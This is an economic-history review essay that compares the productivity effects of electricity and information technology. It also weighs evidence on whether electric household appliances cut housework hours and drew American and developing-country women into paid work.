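| Electricity, 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47 |
| IT, 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30 |
| IT, 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55 |
| IT, 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56 |

IT contributed an average of about 0.9 points a year over the 27 years to 2000, compared with 0.56 for electricity over 30 years. Some of the difference comes from adjusting computer prices for quality, which Crafts estimates adds a little under 0.2 points to the IT figure. Without that adjustment, IT's contribution looks about equal to electricity's before 1995 and still somewhat larger over the whole period.

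Electricity's total also depends heavily on disputed figures for the 1920s. About 0.7 of the 0.98 points a year for that decade come from unit drive, an effect Crafts calculates by spreading the 2.4 points for manufacturing over the whole economy. Without that effect, electricity contributed only about 0.3 points a year even in its best decade. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right that part of the surge was cyclical, the true figure is probably between 0.3 and 0.98. Crafts's estimate for IT includes no similar gain from reorganised workplaces, because he had no reliable measure of it.

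These are all gross contributions, which include the return on money that firms would otherwise have invested in other equipment. They therefore overstate what the economy would have lost without either technology. They are still the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison of the two technologies in business, and they are evidence against the premise that IT lagged.

Jovanovic and Rousseau find that productivity grew more slowly after electricity and IT arrived than in the decades before each, and that the slowdown was worse with IT. This is what one would expect if a new technology disrupts production before improving it. However, the IT-era slowdown began more than a decade before Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, so disruption by computers can't have started it.

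They also find that computers spread less evenly than electricity. By 1975 IT already made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in the six industries that used it most, out of 62, while some others hardly adopted it until after 1985. Adoption of electricity had stopped accelerating by about 1905, while adoption of IT kept accelerating until about 1997. When industries adopt a technology at different times, their gains also arrive at different times, so national productivity rises more slowly and for longer than it would if they had all adopted it together.

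### Falling prices

Triplett objects that computing became cheaper much faster than electricity did. David replies with Sichel's estimates that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 per cent a year in 1987–93. That is close to the 7.0 per cent a year by which the real price of electricity fell in 1899–1948.

David admits that it is odd to compare 6 years with 49, and looks for a period of electrical history about as long after the original inventions. The price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year in 1892–1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year in 1912–20. These figures support Triplett's argument at least as much as David's, because electricity at a similar age was getting cheaper at about a sixth of the pace.

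David argues more convincingly that processor speed overstates what users gained. Operating systems and office programs grew and used up much of the extra processing power, and people left many of the new features unused. The price of useful computing therefore fell more slowly than the price of a calculation.

A faster fall in price can delay adoption at first. In David's model of investment, a firm buys equipment when the annual saving is at least the purchase price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling. With interest at 5 per cent, equipment whose price falls by 7 per cent a year has to save 12 per cent of its price each year to be worth buying now. If the price falls by 20 per cent a year, it has to save 25 per cent. A rapid fall therefore makes firms wait at first and then adopt quickly, so Triplett's point is stronger for the later stages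 of adoption than for the early ones.

David argues that computers and electric motors spread at nearly the same speed. Computers supplied 0.56 per cent of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 18.4 per cent in 1992, and David extrapolates to about 38 per cent in 1997. That share grew by 26.4 per cent a year over 1979–1997, while the share of factory power from motors that drove individual tools and machines grew by 26.2 per cent a year in 1899–1914. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the last five years of the computer series are a projection and the two measures count different things. On the broader measure of electrification, electricity took 25 years to make the same rise that computers made in 18.

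If the projection is roughly right, computers supplied less than 30 per cent of equipment services, well short of half, when the productivity boom began in about 1995.

### What David thought the comparison could prove

David uses the history of the factory only to answer critics who were saying in 1990 that computers had failed. The dynamo showed that a technology could be just as disappointing at that stage and still pay off later. He says this is not a forecast. Firms could keep buying computers without a surge in productivity, and the history of electricity cannot be used to predict how fast computers will spread or what shape the curve will take. He thinks close numerical resemblances between the two eras are "more likely than not" to be coincidences. The path depends on the decisions and expectations of firms and governments, which were not settled in advance.

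Jovanovic and Rousseau noted similarities between the electrification and IT eras and expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. So far, growth has been well below that level.

Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, pointed out a closer parallel. Labour productivity growth also slowed partway through the electrical era, at roughly the same point as the slowdown that began in 2004, after the computer boom, and then accelerated again. If computing had followed the same schedule, a second acceleration would have begun soon after 2012. Instead, slow growth continued until the pandemic (Syverson, 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*).

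That does not rule out a later wave, since the parallel with electrification never implied a date. But it shows that the electrical era is little help in predicting timing after the first surge. In *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson (2018) treated delay as only one of four possible explanations for why growth was weak despite impressive technology. The others were that the optimism was mistaken, that the statistics were missing the gains, and that a few firms were capturing the benefits while others wasted resources fighting over them.

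## Did electric appliances reduce the hours spent on housework?

Nobody recorded the output of American homes as statisticians did that of factories, so researchers have mostly asked whether appliances reduced the hours of housework. *Time Spent in Housework*, by the sociologist Joann Vanek (Scientific American, 1974), reported that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in 1924 and about 55 in 1966. Washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners seemed to have saved these women no time over those four decades. Women with paid jobs did much less housework.

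In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household machines had reduced the drudgery of housework but not the time it took. Washing machines spared people from scrubbing sheets by hand, yet by her figures the average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964.

### Ramey's estimates

The early figures come mainly from studies that the federal government funded under the Purnell Act of 1925. More than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, kept time diaries for a week. Most of the studies found averages between 47 and 57 hours of housework a week. Diaries are more reliable than people's estimates of how long they usually spend on things. In several surveys that asked for such estimates, the answers added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, although a week has only 168.

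Critics of Vanek objected that the women who kept the diaries were not typical of the country. Ramey dealt with this by working out how hours varied with a woman's circumstances. Using tables for 442 housewives in a study by the home economist Maud Wilson, she estimated that

weekly hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × number of children + 16.9 if the youngest is under 1 + 6.9 if the youngest is aged 1 to 5 + 6.1 if the housewife never attended high school

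Ramey then put national averages into the equation. In 1900 the average housewife had 1.94 children at home, 13 per cent had a baby, 31 per cent had a youngest child aged 1 to 5, and about 95 per cent had not attended high school. With these figures, the equation gives about 58 hours of housework a week. With the averages for 1960, it gives 52.5 hours. More schooling accounts for nearly 4 hours of the fall, and changes in the number and ages of children for the rest.

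This method assumes that appliances made no difference between 1900 and 1960, so it can't prove that they made none. But Ramey checked the result against the first nationally representative diary survey, from 1965, in which housewives did 51.8 hours of housework. She also did the reverse, using an equation based on the 1965 survey to predict the hours of Wilson's housewives. The prediction was 51.8 hours, and they actually did 52.7. The two checks are good evidence that similar women worked similar hours in both periods, but appliances may still have saved time that housewives then spent on other chores.

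The table gives Ramey's estimates of weekly hours. Those from 1965 onwards come directly from national surveys.

| Year | Married women without paid jobs | All women aged 18–64 | All men aged 18–64 | Whole population, including children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| 1920 | 55.6 | 44.5 | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| 1940 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 7.7 | 18.5 |
| 1965 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
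| 1975 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| 2005 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's housework fell by about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by about 12 more by 2005, while men's rose by 13 over the whole period. The average across the population rose slightly, mainly because children do little housework and their share of the population fell from 40 to 25 per cent. Among adults, the average fell by about an hour a week. Hours per household fell by 38 per cent, but the average household also had 44 per cent fewer people.

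Even the 6-hour fall in housework before 1965 was due more to rising employment among women than to changes in the hours that employed and non-employed women each spent on it. Women with jobs did less housework than other women, and many more women had jobs by 1965. If only 20 per cent of women had been employed that year, as in 1900, Ramey's figures imply the average would have been 46.6 hours, almost exactly what it was in 1900. This calculation does not show whether appliances helped women to take those jobs.

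Housewives' hours of housework fell most between 1965 and 1975, by about 8 a week, long after most of them had electricity. Changes in family size and schooling explain only about 1 hour of that drop. Time spent on laundry and other care of clothes fell by 3 hours, and time spent on cooking and washing up fell by 2. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had. She also suggests the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as causes, but does not test any of these explanations.

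Ramey's estimates for housewives are much firmer than those for other people. For example, her figure for employed men in 1900 is a guess based on diaries from the 1920s, in which husbands did only 2 or 3 hours of housework a week. When she doubled that figure to 6 hours and also raised her estimates for unmarried women, the 1900 average for people aged 18 to 64 rose by 2.6 hours. The fall over the century would then be about 4 hours instead of 1.5, which is still small given that most homes gained electricity, running water and gas in that time.

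### Why Lebergott found a much larger fall

Many economists believed that time spent on housework had fallen sharply, because the economic historian Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' hours fell by about 42 a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced Lebergott's figures to their sources and found that he had used the wrong table.

The table came from a 1917 dissertation by John Leeds, who had surveyed 60 fairly prosperous Pennsylvania families. The housewives averaged 56 hours of housework a week, and their servants and relatives together did another 46, making 102 hours for the household. Lebergott treated the table's figure for the whole household's cooking and washing up as the housewife's own time. His other source, the social reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, had assumed a 12-hour day of housework in a hypothetical example.

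Leeds's total would be misleading even as an estimate for households, because families with servants did more housework altogether. In a later government study, three-quarters of a group of city households had paid help, and the group did 20 more hours of housework a week than rural households, most of which had no help. The servants' hours were also paid work rather than home production.

Whether a survey counts relatives' housework can also make a large difference to the total. The National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies* describes a survey of 183 Vermont farm homes in which housework took 82.5 hours in a summer week, with housewives doing 78 per cent of it. Comparing that household total with a later figure for housewives alone would show a drop of about 18 hours even if nobody's hours had changed.

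### Less cooking and sewing, more shopping

Total hours hardly changed between the 1920s and 1965, but the work did. Ramey compares three groups of housewives whose households were about the same size:

| Weekly hours | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and washing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Washing, ironing, mending and sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
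| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, managing and travel | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The first three rows cover the jobs that most appliances were supposed to make easier. These jobs took a total of 40.7 hours a week in the towns of the 1920s and 32.9 hours in 1965. By this measure, housework fell by about a fifth.

Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, use this narrower definition to reject Vanek's conclusion. They recovered many of the original government diaries and matched over 93 per cent of the women to their census records, which include details of each woman's family. The time rural women spent cooking and cleaning fell continuously over 85 years, and extra childcare and shopping offset only part of the fall. Most of the change came from women in similar circumstances behaving differently over time,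 rather than from smaller families or more paid work. Gershuny and Harms attribute this partly to labour-saving technology.

This contradicts Ramey less than it seems to, because women could have moved a lot of time from cooking to shopping while their total housework time changed only as much as their schooling and families would predict. But "behaving differently" covers everything the census data could not explain, including canned food and ready-made clothes as well as machines.

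Ready-made clothes seem to have saved more time than the washing machine did. Time spent on clothes fell by more than 4 hours a week between the 1920s and 1965, but Cowan's figures show that laundry time did not fall. If both are right, nearly all of the saving came from less sewing and mending, as families bought clothes that women had once made or repaired. The two sets of figures come from different samples, so the split between laundry and sewing is only approximate.

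Time spent cooking and cleaning kept falling after 1965. The Institute for Social Research's *The kids are all right* reports that married women's housework, not counting childcare and gardening, fell from 26.9 hours a week in 1983 to 15.4 in 2015. Married men's rose only from 6.4 to 7.8, so husbands took over little of what their wives stopped doing.

### Where the saved time went

If appliances made individual chores quicker, something else must have added work. The best-known explanation is that people came to expect cleaner homes and better food. Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, attributes these higher standards largely to new knowledge about disease. Once women learned that germs could kill their children, they saw more value in an hour of cleaning.

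In Mokyr's model, a housewife keeps working until another hour of housework is worth only as much to her as an hour of leisure:

(value of better health × health gained per hour × belief) + enjoyment of the work = value of an hour of leisure

Belief is 0 if she doesn't know that housework affects health and 1 if she understands the effect correctly. It can exceed 1 if she has an exaggerated fear of germs and so cleans more than is good for her. The enjoyment term is negative for unpleasant work. She does more housework and takes less leisure if her belief rises or if a machine makes the work less unpleasant, so removing drudgery can by itself increase the hours spent on housework.

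Mokyr gives plenty of evidence that people tried to persuade women to keep their homes cleaner. One British association of middle-class ladies distributed a million and a half tracts on health and hygiene between 1857 and 1881, and a handbook for teachers in girls' schools warned that "a dirty house is full of poison germs". He doesn't measure how many hours of housework the campaigns added, and he admits that it is hard to distinguish new beliefs about health from a greater liking for cleanliness.

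Evidence from Britain suggests that standards can rise without new machines. Horrell and Humphries (2026), in *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’*, find that working-class wives' housework increased substantially between the late eighteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, although most homes had much the same equipment throughout. They estimate that providing a semi-skilled worker with decent food and lodging took 6 to 8 hours of work a day in Tudor and early modern times and 13 or more once standards had risen. They calculate these hours by dividing the labour cost of board and lodging by a woman's daily wage for casual work. If skilled wages are the right comparison, the later figure is only about 9 hours, which is still above the earlier range.

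Horrell and Humphries give reasons for the increase that are unrelated to machines or germs. Schools inspected children's clothes and cleanliness, and shift work required wives to serve meals and heat baths at several different times of day. Similar pressures could also have increased American housework. If so, housewives in 1965 might have worked more than 52 hours without appliances, and comparing them with women in the 1920s understates the time that appliances saved.

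Appliances may also have led to higher standards. Cowan describes housewives changing two sheets a week instead of one and vacuuming every week, whereas their parents had beaten the rugs twice a year. The sociologist Allison Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, writes that she knows of no proof that appliances caused standards to rise.

The loss of servants is easier to measure. According to Cowan, the number of household servants fell from about 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. Restrictions on immigration then reduced the supply of servants further. Ramey estimates that servants worked 8 hours a week for the average household in 1900 and 1 hour in 1950. Most families had no servants, so the families that employed them lost far more than 7 hours a week. One middle-class wife in the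 1920s said that her appliances "just about offset my lack of a maid". For such families, the machines saved the maid's labour, which doesn't show up in a comparison of housewives' diaries.

Laundry also moved back into the home. By the 1920s nearly every urban neighbourhood had a commercial laundry, and even some very poor families paid a laundress when the wife was ill or worked full time. Cowan argues that a washing machine seemed cheaper than a weekly laundry bill, since no one paid the housewife for her time. This would explain why the time spent on laundry stays flat in her figures, but she doesn't estimate how much washing moved from laundries to homes.

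Time spent on shopping and driving grew more than time on any other housework, by about 6 hours a week for women in towns. Cowan blames the car, arguing that once housewives could drive, grocers and butchers stopped delivering, and mothers began to drive children to places they had once walked to. The diaries clearly show the extra time, though surveys in different decades categorized activities differently. Ramey checked whether this affected the comparison and found a reassuringly close match. A 1968 survey in Syracuse, New York, that used the 1920s categories found 56 hours of housework, while her equation from the 1965 survey predicted 55.2.

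Time spent on childcare rose later. *Time for the family* (Gershuny, 1997), an article in the British magazine *Prospect*, reports that parents' childcare time had doubled since 1961, and that mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961. But Cowan points out that vaccines and antibiotics saved mothers weeks of nursing children through diseases such as measles and pneumonia, so some of the time for shopping and childcare may have come from this saving.

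### Why cheaper appliances need not reduce hours

Ramey uses a small economic model to show that none of this is a paradox. A household wants bought goods, home-made goods such as meals and clean clothes, and leisure. It uses appliances and its own time to make the home-made goods. Let μ be the weight it puts on bought goods, ν the weight on home-made goods, and s the running cost of its appliances, as if it rented them, divided by the value of its housework at the market wage. Then

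market hours / home hours = μ/ν + (1 + μ/ν) × s

The formula follows from the household's budget. For every dollar's worth of time the household puts into housework, it spends s dollars on appliances, so its home-made goods cost 1 + s dollars. Under Ramey's assumptions about preferences, it always spends μ/ν times as much on bought goods as on home-made ones, or μ/ν × (1 + s) dollars. It must therefore earn μ/ν × (1 + s) + s dollars at work to pay for the bought goods and the appliances.

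If μ/ν = 1 and s = 0.25, the ratio of paid work to housework is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. A couple who work 100 hours a week between them would then spend 60 hours in paid jobs and 40 on housework. In this model the total stays at 100 when appliance prices change, because the couple always take the same amount of leisure.

If the price of appliances halves, the effect on housework hours depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily households replace their own labor with machines when machines become relatively cheaper.

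| Elasticity | Appliances per hour of housework | New value of s | Market hours / home hours | Hours of housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 0.50 | 2.0 | 33 |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 0.25 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 0.18 | 1.35 | 42.5 |

With an elasticity of 2, the couple use machines in place of their own labour and spend more time in paid jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, a machine is not much use without someone to run it. The couple want more home-made goods because they now cost less to make, and making more takes extra time. With an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out and the couple still do 40 hours of housework, but with twice as many appliances they produce about 15 per cent more.

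Wages rose about sixtyfold relative to the price of appliances between 1900 and 2005. Ramey uses the growth of appliances per hour of housework over the century to estimate an elasticity of about 0.8, which implies that cheaper appliances would slightly increase hours. She calls the estimate only suggestive, since two series that both rise for a century can look related even if neither affects the other. She also finds almost no relationship between appliance prices and the ratio of market hours to home hours, as expected if the elasticity is close to 1.

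The model assumes that the split of spending between bought and home-made goods never changes, which leaves out an important possibility. Ramey cites work by Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan that relaxes this assumption. If home-made goods are close substitutes for bought ones, better household technology draws work into the home and reduces paid hours, as seems to have happened with laundry.

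### Homes with and without appliances

A more direct test compares families with and without appliances at the same time. At least five of the original Purnell Act researchers noticed that women with modern conveniences spent as much time on housework as women without them. In Wilson's data, after Ramey controlled for children and schooling, having both electricity and plumbing changed housework time by about two minutes a week. But the sample was small and the margin of error is about three and a half hours either way, so a modest saving is quite possible.

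A 1943 study of small towns in Mississippi also suggests that household equipment had little effect on hours of housework. The 80 white and 80 black housewives in the study both did about 53 hours a week, although most of the black families had no running water in the house and only 2 of the 39 poorest had a kitchen sink. Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman studied Australian diaries from 1997 and, according to Ramey, also found no link between appliances and housework.

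These comparisons share a weakness because families with the most housework have the most reason to buy machines. Suppose a machine cuts the time for a load of washing from two hours to one. A family that washes three loads a week by hand spends six hours on laundry, and a family that washes six loads by machine also spends six. Comparing their diaries would show no saving, although the second family would need twelve hours without its machine. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to compare families that got appliances for reasons unrelated to how much housework they had.

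Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, using diaries from 1965 onwards, found the same steep fall in housework between 1965 and 1975 as Ramey did. But a national trend reflects prepared food, smaller families and women's paid work as well as appliances, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Diaries also record time, not effort, so an hour of scrubbing at a washboard counts the same as an hour of loading a washing machine and folding clothes. Cowan describes an early experiment in which a home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student and had her clean a carpet. The student used more energy with a vacuum cleaner than with a stiff broom, although the vacuum left the carpet cleaner. Later vacuum cleaners were easier to use, and few people doubt that running water and washing machines made housework much less exhausting.

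Part of the change in housework since the 1920s was a shift from jobs women liked to jobs they liked less. In both the 1920s and the 1980s, women preferred cooking and sewing to managing the household. In the 1920s, 55 per cent of farm wives said cooking was the job they enjoyed most, and they put laundry and cleaning near the bottom.

The biggest gap in the diaries is that they don't record what the work produced. Poor families in the early twentieth century got by without appliances or servants partly by having fewer clean clothes and eating bought bread and sausages, so they could spend the same hours on housework as a well-equipped home and still live less comfortably. Cowan says that by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. She gives no source, but if this is roughly right and laundry time had stayed near its 1964 level,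 each hour produced more than nine times as much clean laundry as in 1925. The benefit to families would have been smaller than that, because a clean shirt every day is worth less than seven times as much as a clean shirt every week.

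## Did electricity in the home move women into paid work?

In 1900 about 5 per cent of married American women had paid jobs. By 1980 half did, and almost every home had electric appliances. If the appliances made it possible for these women to take jobs, GDP did include part of the gain from household electrification, through what the women produced at work.

### A model of appliances and jobs

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) makes the best-known case that electricity in the home moved women into paid work. Its evidence is a simulated economy in which each couple decides when to buy a set of appliances and whether the wife should take a full-time job. Husbands always have jobs and never do housework. A home without appliances needs 58 hours of housework a week, while a home with them needs 18 and produces eight times as much. The price of the appliances falls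 by 8.3 per cent a year, from about 115 years of an average man's pay in 1905 to 264 hours' pay in the 1980s.

The couple's satisfaction in each period is

0.33 × ln(bought goods) + 0.20 × ln(home-made goods) + 0.47 × ln(leisure)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. A wife's job gives the couple more bought goods but takes 40 hours a week from their leisure. Two adults have 224 waking hours a week between them, of which the husband's job takes 40. Simplified to a single period, the choice looks like this:

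| Household | Leisure if the wife has no job, hours | Leisure if she has a job, hours | Satisfaction lost by working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 126 | 86 | 0.47 × ln(126/86) = 0.18 |
| Appliances | 166 | 126 | 0.47 × ln(166/126) = 0.13 |

In 1980 women earned about 59 per cent of what men did, so a wife's job adds 0.33 × ln(1.59) = 0.15 to the couple's satisfaction. That makes up for the lost leisure only if they have appliances. In 1900 women earned about 48 per cent, so a job adds only 0.13, and a wife has little reason to take one even with appliances.

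In the full model, couples plan over 50 years and wives work for part of that time. Appliances and better pay again reinforce each other:

| Change since 1900 | Married women in paid work in the long run, % |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Women's relative pay rises | 10 |
| Appliances become cheap | 28 |
| Both | 51 |

Appliances alone therefore produce 28 of the 51 percentage points and better pay alone produces 10. The other 13 come from the combination.

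### What the result depends on

Greenwood and colleagues used Lebergott's figures, which show housework falling from 58 hours a week to 18, but Ramey traced those figures to a misread table. She estimates that housewives still did 43.5 hours a week in 1975. If 43.5 replaces 18 in the single-period calculation, a wife who takes a job loses 0.16 and gains 0.15, so she stays at home. This correction may go too far, because housewives do more housework than a home strictly needs, but it removes most of the time saving that leads wives to take jobs in the model.

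Few studies directly measured how much time machines saved. Greenwood and colleagues cite a study of 12 farm wives in 1945–46, which described one of them in detail. Washing and ironing a 38-pound load took her 8.5 hours by the old methods and about 2.4 hours with electrical equipment. She had also gained running water and a water heater, which may account for some of the time saved. One woman's laundry is also weak evidence about total housework, especially since families with machines washed more clothes.

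A second version of the model lets women choose their hours and lets families rent any quantity of appliances. Cheaper appliances again explain about half of the rise in paid work, but only because Greenwood and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between appliances and housework of about 1.5. They chose a value between two estimates, 1.23 and 2.45, and caution that both come from business-cycle data rather than long-run trends. If the elasticity is below 1, as in Ramey's rough estimate of 0.8, cheaper appliances reduce paid work.

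Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a model of 1950–90. In their model, a small narrowing of the pay gap between men and women is enough to explain the rise in married women's working hours, while realistic improvements in household technology have too little effect to explain it. The main version of *Engines of Liberation* largely rules out the possibility that better technology leads people to do more housework, because it fixes in advance how many hours each technology requires.

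However, the pay data also count against the rival explanation. Greenwood and colleagues point out that women's relative pay hardly changed between 1955 and 1980, while their participation in paid work rose rapidly. Something else must have changed in those years, though not necessarily appliances.

Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2001), in an earlier draft of *Engines of Liberation*, also compared American states. An extra $1,000 of appliances per family was associated with a female labour-force participation rate 4 percentage points higher, after controlling for schooling, income, urbanisation and region. The published version omits this comparison. The estimate is imprecise, and it relates women's employment in 1950 to appliance sales over 1946–57, so most of the purchases came after the employment they are meant to explain. Women with jobs could also afford more appliances.

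### Electricity and office work

Electricity may have raised the demand for women's labour as well as the supply. Vidart argues in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that it created jobs that required schooling rather than physical strength, such as secretary and switchboard operator. This gave girls more reason to finish high school, and women who had finished more reason to take paid work. In her model, this mechanism explains a quarter of the rise in women's participation between 1880 and 1940. It also fits the slow fall in housework over those years, which is hard to explain if electricity drew women into work by saving them a lot of time at home.

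Participation among all women rose only from 20.6 per cent in 1900 to 25.8 per cent in 1940, so a quarter of that rise is not many women. Most of the increase among married women came later. Vidart's quarter and the 28 points in *Engines of Liberation* cover different periods and different groups of women, so they should not be added together.

To test her theory, Vidart digitised the 1911 and 1919 editions of a directory of American power stations, each of which gives the location and capacity of more than 5,000 generators. Power companies could not send electricity much further than 50 miles at the time, so she measures a county's electrification by the growth in generating capacity inside its borders and up to 50 miles around them. She then follows individual women through the census. Most women changed their names when they married, so she could link only about 5 per cent of those born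 in 1875–95 from the 1910 census to the 1940 census. She reports that the results support her theory, but such a small group may not be typical.

In *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility*, Vidart (2024) uses genealogical records to follow 4.3 million women, about a third of those in the age group and areas she studies. She tries to separate the effect of new jobs from the effect of appliances by looking at births. Better jobs increase the income a woman would lose if she had to give up work to have children, while appliances make children easier to look after.

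Mothers could seldom take the new jobs, partly because many firms and school boards refused to employ married women. Vidart finds that electrification reduced later births about 83 per cent less among women who were already mothers in 1910 than among women without children. This suggests that job opportunities mattered, although the mothers had already had some of the children they wanted, which could also explain the difference. Births fell further where household electricity was expensive, as we would expect if cheaper electricity let families use appliances that made children easier to raise. Electrification therefore seems to have reduced births by giving women job opportunities and increased them by making childcare easier. In Vidart's model, it explains only 3.1 per cent of the fall in fertility between 1900 and 1940.

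### American farms after 1930

Nearly all American farms had electricity by 1960, but the power grid reached some rural counties many years before others, so economists can compare counties that were otherwise similar.

In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017) find that in the short run electricity increased farm employment, the farm population and the value of rural property. It had little effect on the local economy outside farming, so if appliances freed farm women's time, there was no surge of local non-farm jobs for them to take. Counties that got electricity early grew faster for decades afterwards. The rise in property values is good evidence that people wanted electricity, and Lewis and Severnini conclude that the benefits exceeded the costs even in thinly populated areas. But the rise does not separate the value of an easier life at home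 from the value of electric equipment on the farm.

Some of the early benefit went to children's health. Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960*, uses the same kind of comparison and finds that electricity accounts for 15 to 19 per cent of the fall in rural infant mortality over the period. Electricity had little effect on how many children women had. Pumped water, refrigeration and easier washing are likely reasons for the health gains, and none of them required a mother to take a job.

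### Tests in poorer countries

Several poor countries have extended their grids recently enough for researchers to survey families before and after they got electricity. The economist Taryn Dinkelman studied South Africa's programme to connect rural households and found in 2011 that it raised women's employment within five years. Women's wages fell while men's earnings rose. Women's wages should have risen if employers had wanted more female workers, so the fall suggests more women were looking for work. This is probably the best evidence that electricity released women from housework, though Dinkelman thinks it also helped people start very small businesses.

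The result depends heavily on how Dinkelman compared communities. Governments don't connect villages at random, so she used the slope of the land to predict which communities would get electricity, since power lines are more expensive to build on steep land. Gunther Bensch, Gunnar Götz and Jörg Peters published a critique of her study in 2020. Barron and Torero explain the general problem with the method in *Electrification and Time Allocation* (2014). Steep land also makes roads, schools and hospitals more expensive and affects which crops farmers can grow, so women in flatter places might find more work for any of those reasons.

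Barron and Torero avoided this problem with an experiment in northern El Salvador, where households had to pay about $100 for a safety inspection before they could connect. Out of 500 households, the researchers randomly chose 200 to receive a voucher for 20 per cent off the fee and another 200 to receive one for 50 per cent off. The vouchers made households 11 to 19 percentage points more likely to connect.

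According to Barron and Torero, an electricity connection made women 46 percentage points more likely to do paid work outside farming and 25 points more likely to run a business from home. They found no clear change for men. The women mostly cooked food for sale or took in washing and ironing, and their businesses earned about $1,000 a year on average. Connected households also bought refrigerators, blenders and washing machines, which these women used to do housework for pay. They still worked at home, but the work now fell within GDP's production boundary because it was paid.

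The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The vouchers led only about 16 per cent of households to connect, and the estimated effect of a connection rests on that small group. If vouchers raise connections by 16 percentage points and women's employment by 7.4 points, the estimated effect of a connection is roughly 7.4 / 0.16 = 46 points. Dividing by 0.16 also makes any chance difference between the groups about six times larger. The estimate that connections made children 96 points more likely to do household chores looks too large, since about two-thirds of them already did chores.

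In a randomised experiment in rural Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram found that connecting homes to electricity had no meaningful medium-run effect on economic outcomes, health or education. They offered households connections at different subsidised prices, and demand dropped sharply as the price rose. Families who did connect used very little electricity.

Waiting longer may not help. Masselus et al. (2024) returned to 41 communities in rural Rwanda that had received electricity up to ten years earlier. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and in the connected households, use of electricity and appliances was low and had not grown.

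### Why a connection may change little

Electric light lets a family stay up later, but it doesn't reduce the work of washing clothes. To save hours of housework, a family needs the money or credit to buy a machine, enough income to run it, and often running water. To earn money from a machine, they also need customers, as Barron and Torero point out.

These conditions multiply. Suppose that half of the households in a village connect, as in Rwanda, and that a tenth of those buy a washing machine that saves six hours a week. The last two figures are invented. The average saving per household is 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, a week. If women spend a third of that time on paid work, the average increase is six minutes a week, which no survey would detect. A study of such a village could correctly find that the grid had no visible effect on women's employment, even though the machines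 saved their owners a lot of time.

American families also bought their appliances gradually. The 2001 draft by Greenwood and colleagues reports that in 1926, 71 per cent of homes with electricity had an electric iron but only 36 per cent had an electric washing machine. Automatic washing machines with a spin cycle appeared in about 1940, and clothes dryers became popular in the 1950s. Measuring women's response from the arrival of electricity therefore exaggerates how long they took to respond to the machines that saved the most time.

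### How long the change took

Costa (2000) describes American women entering paid work in successive generations. Factory girls came first, followed by unmarried office workers in the early twentieth century. Married women entered in the late 1950s, mostly in clerical jobs with few prospects, and women with long professional training came later still. Most households had electric service by 1929, about three decades before married women took up office work on a large scale.

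Jobs explain this order better than appliances do. Unmarried women went into offices first, although they had the least housework. Rich families were the first to buy appliances, but wives in those families were the least likely to do paid work. In 1940, among white wives without young children, 30 per cent of those whose husbands earned under $200 a year had or were looking for a job, compared with 11 per cent of those whose husbands earned $2,000 or more. The need for money explains much of that gap, but the gap still shows that saving time at home was not enough to move women into paid work.

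By 1965, differences in appliance ownership could no longer explain why some women had paid jobs and others did not. In the figures that Greenwood and colleagues reproduce, 90 per cent of families with a working wife had a washing machine, compared with 98 per cent of families where the wife had no job. Ownership of vacuum cleaners was almost the same in both groups. This comparison cannot rule out that appliances made it easier for women in both groups to take a job.

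Lewis has suggested why appliances might take a generation to affect women's employment. In his model, better household technology may not increase a mother's employment, but it encourages parents to invest more in their daughters' education, and the daughters then work more as adults. If so, a study that follows women for five years after electrification will miss most of the effect. The two explanations would also be hard to separate, because the daughters would need suitable jobs when they left school.

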